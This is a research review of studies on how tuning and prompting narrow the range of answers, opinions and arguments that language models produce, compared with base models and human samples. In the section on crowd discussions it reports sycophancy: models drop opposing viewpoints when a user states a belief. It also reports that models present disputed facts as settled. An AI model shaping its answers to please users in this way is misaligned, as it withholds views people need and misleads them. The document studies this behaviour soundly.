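West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model came fairly close to an even split, though it picked 7 slightly more often than other numbers. The tuned versions picked 7 far more often than the base model did, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even split on a standard statistical measure.

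The same pattern appeared in rock-paper-scissors, where the models played against a program that could see their probabilities. The base model with 70 billion parameters lost 15 more rounds than it won per 100 played. The deficit was 21 after instruction tuning alone and 50 after Meta's full tuning. In each of four poetry contests, human judges found a base model's poem the most original, but it was their overall favourite in only one.

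Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated each model's probability for every number in a range, which removed sampling error. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from an even split. For numbers up to 30, the total variation distance from an even split was 0.135 for the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B and 0.966 for the tuned version, which put practically all its probability on 17.

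Ansari's results also separate habits that tuning exaggerates from habits it creates. Base models already chose the first and last numbers in a range only 30 to 60% as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never chose them. But base models gave round numbers such as 10 and 20 about their fair share, while tuned models gave them at most 12% of that share. However, the base models continued a list of two worked examples, while the tuned models answered in a chat format, so a base model might also avoid round numbers if its prompt looked like a chat.

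Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used tasks on which people differ, such as which colour goes with a word or which two politicians are most alike. Preference-tuned models generally gave less varied answers than their counterparts without preference tuning. On the colour task the average difference was about half a point, on a scale where people scored 15.8. People's judgements also varied more about politicians than about animals, but the models' judgements generally did not. The study provides little evidence about base models, because nearly all its comparisons start from an instruction-tuned model. Murthy and colleagues excluded the one base model, Llama 2, because it gave so many invalid answers.

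Comparisons of base and tuned models are often confounded. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) points out two weaknesses in its own comparison: tuning changes the model's competence as well as the variety of its output, and the base model needs a different kind of prompt. A base model that drifts off topic will look varied on most measures, whatever views it expresses.

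### Following one model through tuning

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, gives the most detailed account of where variety disappears. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 replies to each prompt. They measured variety of meaning as the average cosine distance between the replies' embeddings.

All the versions come from one base model, by three routes. The Think route begins with instruction tuning on 2.3 million reasoning traces that two other models generated. The Instruct route begins with instruction tuning on examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. Both continue with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after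 each stage, averaged over all 15 tasks, and the final percentage on PRISM, a set of value-laden conversations.

| Route | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | PRISM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% | 22% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% | 22% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% | 95% |

After instruction tuning, the Think version had lost 62% of its variety and the Instruct version 38%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two related teacher models cover a narrow range of answers. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the Think version, which had already lost 62%. Broader data restored part of that loss, but preference tuning then removed most of what had been restored, and the two routes ended with almost the same level of variety.

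The collapse does not depend on the model writing out its reasoning first. When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, variety on PRISM stayed at about a quarter of the base model's. A difference in temperature does not explain the collapse either. The researchers ran every model at 0.6, and the base model's variety was only 11% lower at that temperature than at its recommended settings.

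RL-Zero training changed the replies much less than the other routes did, so its result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety than it seems, even though this training had no pull towards a reference model. A judge model preferred the final Think model's PRISM replies to the base model's 94% of the time, but preferred the RL-Zero models' replies only 52 to 63% of the time. Where reinforcement learning did change behaviour, variety could fall sharply. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the RL-Zero model trained on general tasks kept just under half of the base model's variety.

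The 78% loss on PRISM is the figure closest to this report's subject, but it measures the spread of meaning in whole replies, not the number of positions. Variety of wording roughly tripled on both the Think and Instruct routes. The researchers used a classifier to score whether replies contradicted one another. A score above 1 meant that contradiction outweighed agreement. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's replies became far more alike in meaning but still contradicted each other almost as much. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different positions or incoherence, and they say their measures do not show which perspectives disappear.

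### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

A model's replies become less varied when it stops making mistakes. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 replies and over the correct ones alone.

On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, variety over all replies fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Variety over correct replies fell from 0.123 to 0.091, about a tenth as much. Most of the base model's variety on this task came from incorrect replies. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, the researchers attribute 83% of the loss of variety to narrowing among correct replies. For mathematics, they attribute 57 to 64% to it.

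The split is approximate because a prompt needs at least two correct answers to count towards the second measure. A weak base model will produce two correct answers mostly on easier problems, where correct answers may be more alike. If so, the method understates how much tuning narrowed the range of correct answers.

PRISM has no answer key, so its 78% could resemble either extreme. The judge strongly preferred the tuned replies, which suggests that some of the lost variety was poor writing or irrelevant text. This preference does not show how much, since a judge may also prefer an assistant's polished style.

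### Whether tuning reveals a preference or creates it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn to converge during pretraining and that tuning only reveals or magnifies it. They first used the 100 requests from the hivemind study to measure how similar a model's replies were after each stage of tuning. For two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, the average similarity was already 0.71 to 0.81 after instruction tuning and rose to 0.81 to 0.84 by the final stage. They call this increase modest, but measured as distance, the later stages removed 13 to 34% of the remaining variety. The comparison also lacks a human baseline, and without a base model it can't show when the convergence began.

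Their tuning experiments address that question more directly. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the format "[subject] is a …", none of which used the five test subjects. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each test subject. Each subject had a clear most common answer that did not come from the tuning examples: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and, more weakly, a compass for hope. On average, the most common answer made up 39% of the samples. Decoding caused part of this concentration, because the share fell to 30% when the researchers removed their 90% cut-off.

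Next, they added one metaphor per subject to the tuning set and trained again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's average share rose from 39 to 69%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison reached only 1 to 12%. Food comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, did not take hold at all, even though the test used the same request as training and the model had seen the example about 14 times. This limits the earlier argument that tuning on one answer per request eliminates the alternatives, because a single answer may have little effect if the base model assigns it a low probability.

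Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their next experiment contradicts the strong form of that claim. When they put five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor into the tuning set, the model learned it, though the copies made up less than 1% of the examples. Commercial tuning sets may contain thousands of examples with the same slant, so tuning could plausibly introduce a preference that the base model lacked. Ansari's finding about round numbers also supports this possibility.

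### How a prompt changes a base model's range

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without tuning them. For plain completion, they used an unfinished sentence that introduced a metaphor about the subject. The answers varied widely, and the metaphors for time included a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, so that it opened like an assistant's reply. The table shows the most common comparison in 100 answers to this second prompt.

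| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Time is the extreme case, and most of the other favourites are below half. Plain completion may also look more varied than it is, because its answers often did not fit the "time is a …" pattern, which made the program that extracted the comparisons less reliable.

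The examples in the prompt affected the output as much as its opening did. When the prompt included three well-known metaphors about other subjects, 99% of the base model's comparisons for time were to a river or a thief. With three less conventional metaphors, the share was 29%, and the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons. The base model had learned many ways to describe time, and the prompt determined how many of them appeared.

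A model can favor the majority view after certain prompts without having a narrow distribution overall, as the voting-age example shows. Suppose 10% of the texts on the question read like an assistant's reply, and these split 96/4/0 between keeping the age, lowering it and abolishing it. If all other texts split about 67/27/6, the total is still about 70/25/5. A model that has learned both kinds of text perfectly gives the full range of views overall, but almost only the majority view after an assistant-style opening. Tuning that makes the model treat every request as the start of an assistant's reply would move its output from 70/25/5 to 96/4/0, even if it changed nothing else.

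Karouzos and colleagues found a large drop in variety from the base model to its tuned versions, and Fortier and colleagues found that a few words can produce a similar drop in the base model itself. Both results follow if the base model already contains a narrow way of answering and tuning selects it.

But selection can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a base model given an assistant-style opening should have the same favourite metaphors as its tuned version. Llama 3.1 kept the river and the shadow after the researchers' light tuning, but its favourites for the other three subjects changed from a time machine to a photograph, from a bridge to a map and from a light to a compass. Either the tuning, which used only 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, or the difference in prompts caused these changes.

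The results also don't support blaming the pretraining objective. Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may arise naturally from the objectives of language model training, but the same pretraining objective produced the varied answers under plain completion. If the training text that resembles an assistant's replies is narrow, a model that matches it will give narrow replies too. The researchers did not measure whether that text is narrow. They report only a preliminary finding that frequency in the training text does not by itself predict which answers a model converges on.

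### Base models that have read assistants

Recent base models may have learned the narrow assistant style from chatbot replies on the web or from instruction examples like those in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may therefore lead a base model to imitate earlier tuned models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other two models to converge. In that case, the narrowing would be present before the model's own tuning but would have been caused by the tuning of another model.

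Older base models offer a partial check. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that OpenAI's davinci-002 reproduced human variation in style very well, and suggests that this was partly because it was the last model in the study trained without text from earlier language models. But the newer Llama 3.1 base model had the best overall result, so exposure to such text has not removed its stylistic range. A better test would repeat the assistant-style prompt on Pythia, whose training text dates from before ChatGPT. If Pythia's output also narrowed to rivers and thieves, imitation of chatbots could not be the reason.

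All of this evidence concerns numbers, games, metaphors or general similarity. Metaphors differ from viewpoints because omitting an unusual metaphor excludes nobody, and a request for a metaphor may invite a familiar one. Fortier and colleagues also chose metaphors because earlier work had found them highly convergent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to disputed questions.

Tuning made models give neutral answers to political questions more often, an effect that the metaphor experiments could not detect. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests political stances using politicians' social media posts, compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2% for Qwen. When a model gives more neutral answers, it gives less room to every position, including the majority's. This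 would register as convergence on a similarity score, although the model has not shifted towards the most popular view.

### Counting viewpoints in the training text

To settle the question, researchers would need to count viewpoints in an open training corpus and compare the counts with samples from the base model and its tuned versions. Olmo 3 is suitable because its training text and intermediate models are public. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts for a view that 5% of people hold.

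| Where the view is lost | Training text | Base model, plain prompt | Base model, assistant-style prompt | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Pretraining | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Assistant-style contexts | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Tuning | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Interpreting the third row would require counting how often the view appears in training text that reads like an assistant's reply. If its share there is also 1%, the base model is reproducing that text accurately. If the share is 5%, the model has become too narrow in that context.

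The decoding settings in both 2026 studies would hide whether the narrowing is present before tuning. In the simplest case, where each view is a single choice, a temperature of 0.6 turns a base model's 70/25/5 split into about 84/15/1, and the 95% cut-off that Karouzos and colleagues used then removes the smallest view completely. Their check at a temperature of 1 used a 70% cut-off, which would leave only the majority view. The 90% cut-off in the metaphor experiments would also remove a 5% view. Answering the question would require sampling from the models' unmodified probabilities.

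The samples would also need to be much larger. Even with no cut-off, 16 replies would miss a 5% view 44% of the time. With 1,000 replies to a question, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 5% from 2.5%. Neutral and incoherent replies would need their own categories, so that a base model's rambling does not count as diversity of views and a tuned model's refusal to take sides does not count as support for the majority.

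## Whether models voice fewer viewpoints than people do

Tests using random numbers and metaphors can show that a model's output is narrow, but they don't measure its range of opinions. Other studies compare models with people on contested questions, taking the human views from surveys, essays, reviews and online discussions. Most find fewer views or arguments in the models' output than in the human sample. Few include a base model, which makes it harder to tell whether the loss comes from pretraining or later training.

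### Multiple-choice surveys

Researchers started with opinion surveys because polling organisations had already put the same questions to thousands of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from American surveys. That year, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues also built GlobalOpinionQA, which reports opinion distributions by country, according to Wu and Bodhwani.

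OpinionQA infers a model's opinions from the probabilities of the first token of its answer, not from its written replies. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. Suppose the voting-age question has options A, B and C, and the model gives A a probability of 0.42, B 0.15 and C 0.03. The other 0.40 goes to tokens such as "I" or "My", which would begin a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.60 gives 70%, 25% and 5%, which researchers can compare with the survey.

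This method gives exact shares without thousands of samples, and no decoding cut-off can remove a 5% view. But it leaves out the 40% of replies that begin some other way. If all of those argued for A, users would see a split of 82/15/3.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) summarizes OpinionQA as revealing substantial gaps between the models' answers and the opinions of demographic groups. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) cites GlobalOpinionQA, among other work, for the finding that models' opinions reflect only a small part of the world. Such gaps show that the shares are wrong, but wrong shares don't always mean flattening. A model that answered 30/60/10 would be far from the population's 70/25/5, but it would overrepresent both minority views.

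The result also depends on how researchers collect the models' answers. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using prompts that described the person whose answer the model had to predict. They presented the options in four versions, as letters or in full and in the original or reversed order. With first-token probabilities, the largest models' answers to the four versions agreed only weakly, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models wrote freely and then classified their own text, agreement rose to 0.76. On seven questions from OpinionQA, however, changing the method shifted a 0-to-1 accuracy score by at most about 0.08, compared with up to 0.24 for predicting German votes.

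Multiple-choice answers are also an unreliable guide to what a model writes. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about political statements. The written explanations had more in common than the chosen options suggested. Two replies can therefore take different positions with the same stock arguments, so counting the chosen options may overstate the variety users read. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives another reason to collect free text, since agree-or-disagree scales can pick up a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it sees.

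Models may have learned more about minority opinion than their answers show. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, in which models were generally more accurate when they stated a population's split directly than when they reproduced it through sampled answers. Ahnert and colleagues likewise got the closest match to real groups by asking for a percentage for every option. Both results suggest that at least some of the loss occurs when a model produces answers from what it has learned, but neither study followed a model through training to find out where.

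### Whether one reply represents people who disagree

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models against the Overton standard, under which a single reply should set out all reasonable views. They used 60 questions and recruited a representative sample of 1,208 people from the US. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

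The participants wrote their own answers and voted on at least ten answers by others, and the researchers used the votes to sort people into viewpoints. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average. The poster for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* gives an example about carbon emissions in which 49 people wanted strict rules, three wanted rules balanced against economic costs, and eight wanted companies to be free to emit. A reply that satisfied only the first group would cover one of the three viewpoints but 82% of the people.

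Low scores therefore point to views missing from individual replies, but they don't show whether those views would appear in replies to other users. A score of 1 is also hard to reach, since few people could write an answer that satisfied both supporters and opponents of regulation. The smallest groups also add noise, because the average for a group of three depends heavily on each rating.

### Arguments in public debates

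Essays show which side a writer takes and why. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates on the New York Times website and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in Boston Review, a political magazine. Five models from different companies then answered the same questions. The human essays provide a baseline that Jiang and colleagues' hivemind study lacked. Another model extracted the arguments from each essay and judged which substantially overlapped. On a test of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

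The researchers calculated how many arguments had no match in a small sample of arguments of the same kind. For main arguments, the sample contained at most five on the same debate. They compared supporting reasons only among essays that shared a main argument.

| Arguments with no match | People | Models, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
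| Supporting reasons, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

A main argument in this study is much narrower than a position such as A, B or C. If five people from the voting-age population each stated their position, only about 13% of the answers would match no one else's. Reaching 65% would take about ten equally common answers. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, and others discussed religious purification or differences between cultures.

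The models were much closer to people in the sides they took. In debates with two clear sides, 56% of the models' essays supported the proposition and 35% opposed it, compared with 50% and 43% of the human essays. The models took a strong stance in 63% of their essays, and people did in 76% of theirs. A survey that recorded only agreement or disagreement would therefore have missed most of the narrowing.

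Two features of the study design may exaggerate the contrast in main arguments. First, under the plain prompt, each model contributed one representative argument, however many essays it had written. If five models each reproduced the 70/25/5 split perfectly, the representative answer would normally be A for all five, and none would be unique, even though one reply in twenty still expressed C. The 3.4% therefore shows that different models share a typical argument, but each model may still produce rarer ones. Second, the human writers were invited by editors, who usually look for different angles when they set up a debate, so a random sample of the public might repeat the same arguments more often.

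A second experiment gives better evidence of missing arguments. Kim and colleagues asked each model for as many essays as there were human contributors and told it to make them as different as possible. The share of main arguments with no match rose, ranging from 45% for the GPT model to 82% for Gemini, but a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made.

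Depending on the model, 40 to 52% of the main arguments in these varied essays on the New York Times debates matched nothing a human contributor had written. Some may still be views that people hold, since a view held by 5% of people would be absent from a random group of five writers 77% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani point out that benchmarks in general have the same problem, because even a diverse group of raters can't reveal a viewpoint that is missing from the list they are rating.

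Supporting reasons differed in kind as well as number. People tended to name a specific case or measure, such as the flood defences that failed during Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes separated from cars. Models more often cited unnamed research or abstract principles. Their essays also followed a more regular plan, which makes essays feel alike but does not exclude any viewpoint. In the New York Times debates, models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29% of the time, compared with 12% for people, who more often added further support.

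Memorisation of the debates is unlikely to explain the narrowing. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of them too recent to be in the training text of three of the models, 84% of human main arguments had no match, compared with 36% of the models'. Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, and each preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones in 59 to 75% of debates. This is consistent with the theory that preference tuning rewards familiar answers. But the study tested no base models and did not establish that developers had tuned the five models with evaluators like these, so it can't identify the cause.

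### Rare themes in reviews and stories

Majer and colleagues used 1,500 human reviews per book, which offer far more human answers to each question than a debate with five invited writers. When simply asked for a review, GPT-4.1 covered 41% of the themes that people raised, and Gemini 2.5 covered 72%. OLMo 2 1B covered 73% with only about a billion parameters, so a lack of capacity can't easily explain GPT-4.1's low figure. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GPT-4.1's coverage to 52%.

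Even the 98% that Gemini reached with personas conceals a loss of variety, because rarer themes still had a smaller share than they did among people. The human reviews were about as varied as a set of 32 equally common themes. The equivalent number was 22 for Gemini with personas and nine for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt. (These figures convert the average entropies that Majer and colleagues report.)

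The missing viewpoints included unfavourable ones. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the human reviews averaged 0.03, while GPT-4.1's averaged 0.92 with a plain prompt and 0.66 with personas. With the plain prompt, its star ratings also varied less than half as much as people's.

Majer and colleagues divided whole reviews into five groups by counting how many sentences in each review addressed each theme. Models covered only 1.4 to 2.5 of these groups on average, but this finding is harder to interpret because a review's length may have influenced its group. If a model writes reviews of a standard length, they could fall into the same group even when their opinions differ. The improvement with personas shows that the prompt accounts for some of the missing themes, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the training text from those of tuning.

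Yang and colleagues compared models with a second human sample of the same size, which shows how much would be missing by chance. Their tasks included thinking of unusual uses for an object and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response had a similar embedding. At a temperature of 1, five open models covered 50 to 55% of the human responses on average, depending on the task, while the second human sample covered about 89%. The gap was wider for unusual responses than for typical ones. At a temperature of 0.3, the models covered only 21 to 40%, so decoding can account for much of the loss.

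None of these tasks involves a dispute, and an embedding can reflect style as well as content. But the matched human sample rules out small model samples as the only reason unusual responses were missing. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

### What happens when a user states an opinion

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who joined a discussion of their own accord. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, two about economics and politics and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Its test, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single opinions and groups the equivalent ones. A model then lists possible opinions on the same question, and a second model checks how many of the groups the list covers.

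When the prompt revealed what the user believed, the models covered fewer of the opinions on the other side. Mundada and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. The researchers changed only the stated belief, so the experiment identifies a cause, at least for this additional loss. Sycophancy is different from a pull towards the majority. If a user wanted to abolish the voting age, for example, sycophancy would tend to hide the majority's view.

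Including a belief in the prompt also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. Mundada and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2%. They also had human raters check 100 of the automatic matches, and the raters agreed with 80% of them. Most of the errors came from matching too leniently, so the models' true coverage is probably lower than measured.

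Reddit's users are not representative of the public, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the site. A reviewer suggested comparing open models before and after preference tuning, but the researchers left this comparison for future work. Without it, the study can't show that preference tuning makes models sycophantic.

### Variety in factual claims

People who agree on the facts of a topic may still choose different ones to mention. Wright and colleagues studied this choice in 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They applied 200 request templates, such as a request for an essay, to each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and historical events in 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning, so differences in wording should not count as variety.

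Their score is again the exponential of the entropy, which gives the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the sample. A sample of fixed size would include nearly all the claims a repetitive model produces but only some of those a varied model produces. The researchers therefore reduced the samples until each included about the same estimated share of its source's claims.

Every model produced less varied claims than the first 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results scored 3,110 on average, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. Wright and colleagues think the gap is at least this large, because on some topics they could not reduce the models' samples enough to match the search sample's low coverage. However, they sampled from the models with a 90% cut-off, which may have removed some rare claims.

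Newer models were generally more varied than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 had the largest gains. The trend contradicts the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform, but it doesn't show which change in training was responsible. Newer models may also write longer or more detailed answers, which would add claims without necessarily adding viewpoints.

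Giving the models passages from search results raised their scores by about 660 points, from an average of about 940. The same models answered with and without the passages, so the passages caused the increase. They helped most on general topics and on topics from countries such as the United States, India and France. The gains were larger where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across countries. Models can therefore express more variety when they are given varied text.

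Larger models produced less varied claims. Small models scored about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so give more predictable answers. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more obscure scholarly works, because a model can know rare material and still usually mention the best-known facts. Errors may also contribute to the difference, since small models tend to make more of them and each new false claim increases the score. Wright and colleagues say that readers should consider diversity alongside accuracy.

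For eight countries, the study also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more for five countries and the local pages significantly more for none. This result would follow if the training data were skewed toward English sources, or if the models had learned both versions but relied on English sources when prompted in English.

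Models also tend to present disputed facts as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes, and a reasoning mode made the results worse overall. In this test, a viewpoint is missing when a single reply leaves out an alternative answer it should have mentioned.

### Why the studies reach different answers

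The studies reach different results partly because they apply different standards. Gemini covered 98% of the themes in book reviews, but no model scored above 0.41 on the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found nearly identical main arguments across models, while Wright and colleagues found growing variety. Three imaginary models answering the voting-age question show how much the choice of standard matters.

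| Measure | Always argues for A | Argues for one view per reply, split 70/25/5 | Describes all three views, then favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that favour C | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Views in one reply | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Views in 100 replies | 1 of 3 | Almost always 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Most common main argument | A | A | A |

The plain-prompt comparison by Kim and colleagues would not distinguish between these models, because all three usually favour A. The third model would do best on the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The second and third would both score highly on a count of themes across many replies, like that of Majer and colleagues. Gemini's 98% also came from at least 100 reviews per book, each written with a different persona, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored individual replies.

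The trend towards more varied claims is compatible with the convergence of arguments, because the two studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues counted every relevant claim in long answers to 200 requests and compared new models with old ones. Kim and colleagues reduced each essay to one main argument and compared models with people. A newer model could mention many more facts about a dispute than its predecessor and still reach the same conclusion as other models.

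## Whether a model can speak for a group, or edit its members' writing, without making them alike

A model that has learned minority views but seldom expresses them might still do so when asked for a particular group's view. Researchers also have a practical reason to test this, because interest is growing in using model answers instead of human ones in polls, user studies and behavioural experiments (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*).

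It is easier for a model to give a group's typical view than to represent the range of views among its members. In the small group that split 20/20/60 on the voting age, the 60% would abolish the limit. A model that gives this answer every time it speaks for the group leaves out the 40% who disagree. A test of how well a model represents a group therefore has to compare the variety of the model's answers with the variety of the members' views.

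### Sixteen identities and four models

Wang and colleagues made this comparison with 3,200 participants in the United States. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. The researchers told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America, and asked it the same open questions as the human participants. One question was what life is like with that identity. Others concerned political issues, such as immigration, on which the groups being compared tend to differ most. There were also small tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model and 100 from members of the group, and measured variety in four ways:

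- the share of an answer's words and word pairs that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the average distance between the embeddings of two answers
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of categories, out of five, that the 100 answers covered on a scale such as very liberal to very conservative.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of the five rating categories. That result is less certain than the others because people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 avoided extreme ratings, the models' answers would seem less varied than they were. The other three measures, which don't depend on ratings, also showed less variety in the models' answers.

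In answers about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. By contrast, one human participant wrote of misconceptions about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary, and another used both "he" and "they".

The models also portrayed some groups as outsiders imagine them. On the question about daily life, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The comparisons covered four models and six measures of similarity. When GPT-4 was speaking as a person with impaired vision, its answer about immigration mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in the tasks about messages, where people's answers differed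 little between groups.

The models exaggerated the differences between groups, even though they understated the differences within each group. Their answers changed more from one identity to another than even the outsiders' imitations did. Chae and colleagues' simulated survey respondents showed the same exaggeration when the prompt gave only the respondent's country.

### Names and temperature

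Web text gives its author's name more often than the author's race. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers for Black men and Black women usually became more like what members of those groups said, though differences remained, and Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for white men and women. The improvement suggests that the models had learned more about these groups than their answers to the labels showed. But a name can't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, and the models portrayed those groups especially badly.

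Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety. The researchers tried GPT-4 at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Its share of unusual words matched people's only at 1.4, where its answers broke down into nonsense, and the other three measures were still lower than people's.

In the voting-age example, if tuning has sharpened a 70/25/5 split to 88/11/0.5, a temperature of 1.4 brings it back only to about 80/18/2. A temperature of 2 would restore the original split, but it would also flatten the probabilities at every other token, including those where only one word makes sense, so the text can become incoherent before the minority views return.

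The experiment can't separate the effects of the likelihood loss from those of later tuning, but one model, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, allows a partial check. Its developer had removed moralising answers from the tuning data, yet its output was still less varied than people's, so training on such answers can't be the whole cause. It also made every group sound more liberal than its members were, by a wider margin than the other three models did. Asking a base model the same questions would be a stronger test.

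### Simulated philosophers

The four models date from 2023. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a profession known for disagreement. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to a survey of 100 philosophical questions. They then gave each model each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and had it answer as that philosopher. They coded the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance for each question. They also measured how strongly each feature of a profile, such as a specialism, correlated with each position.

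| Source | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between profile and position |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The pattern resembles the one from 2023, with too little variety overall and too strong a link between a person's label and their opinions. GPT-5.1 did no better than the older GPT-4o on either measure.

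Decoding may account for much of this. Shi and Haupt used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model has learned that specialists in some field favour a position by 60 to 40 and other philosophers oppose it by 60 to 40. At a temperature of 0, all the simulated specialists accept the position and all the other simulated philosophers reject it. If the two groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.2 becomes a correlation of 1. Where both groups favour the position, all the simulated philosophers agree and the variance is zero. The comparison is also uneven because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, mostly in their own fields, while the models answered 36 to 70%.

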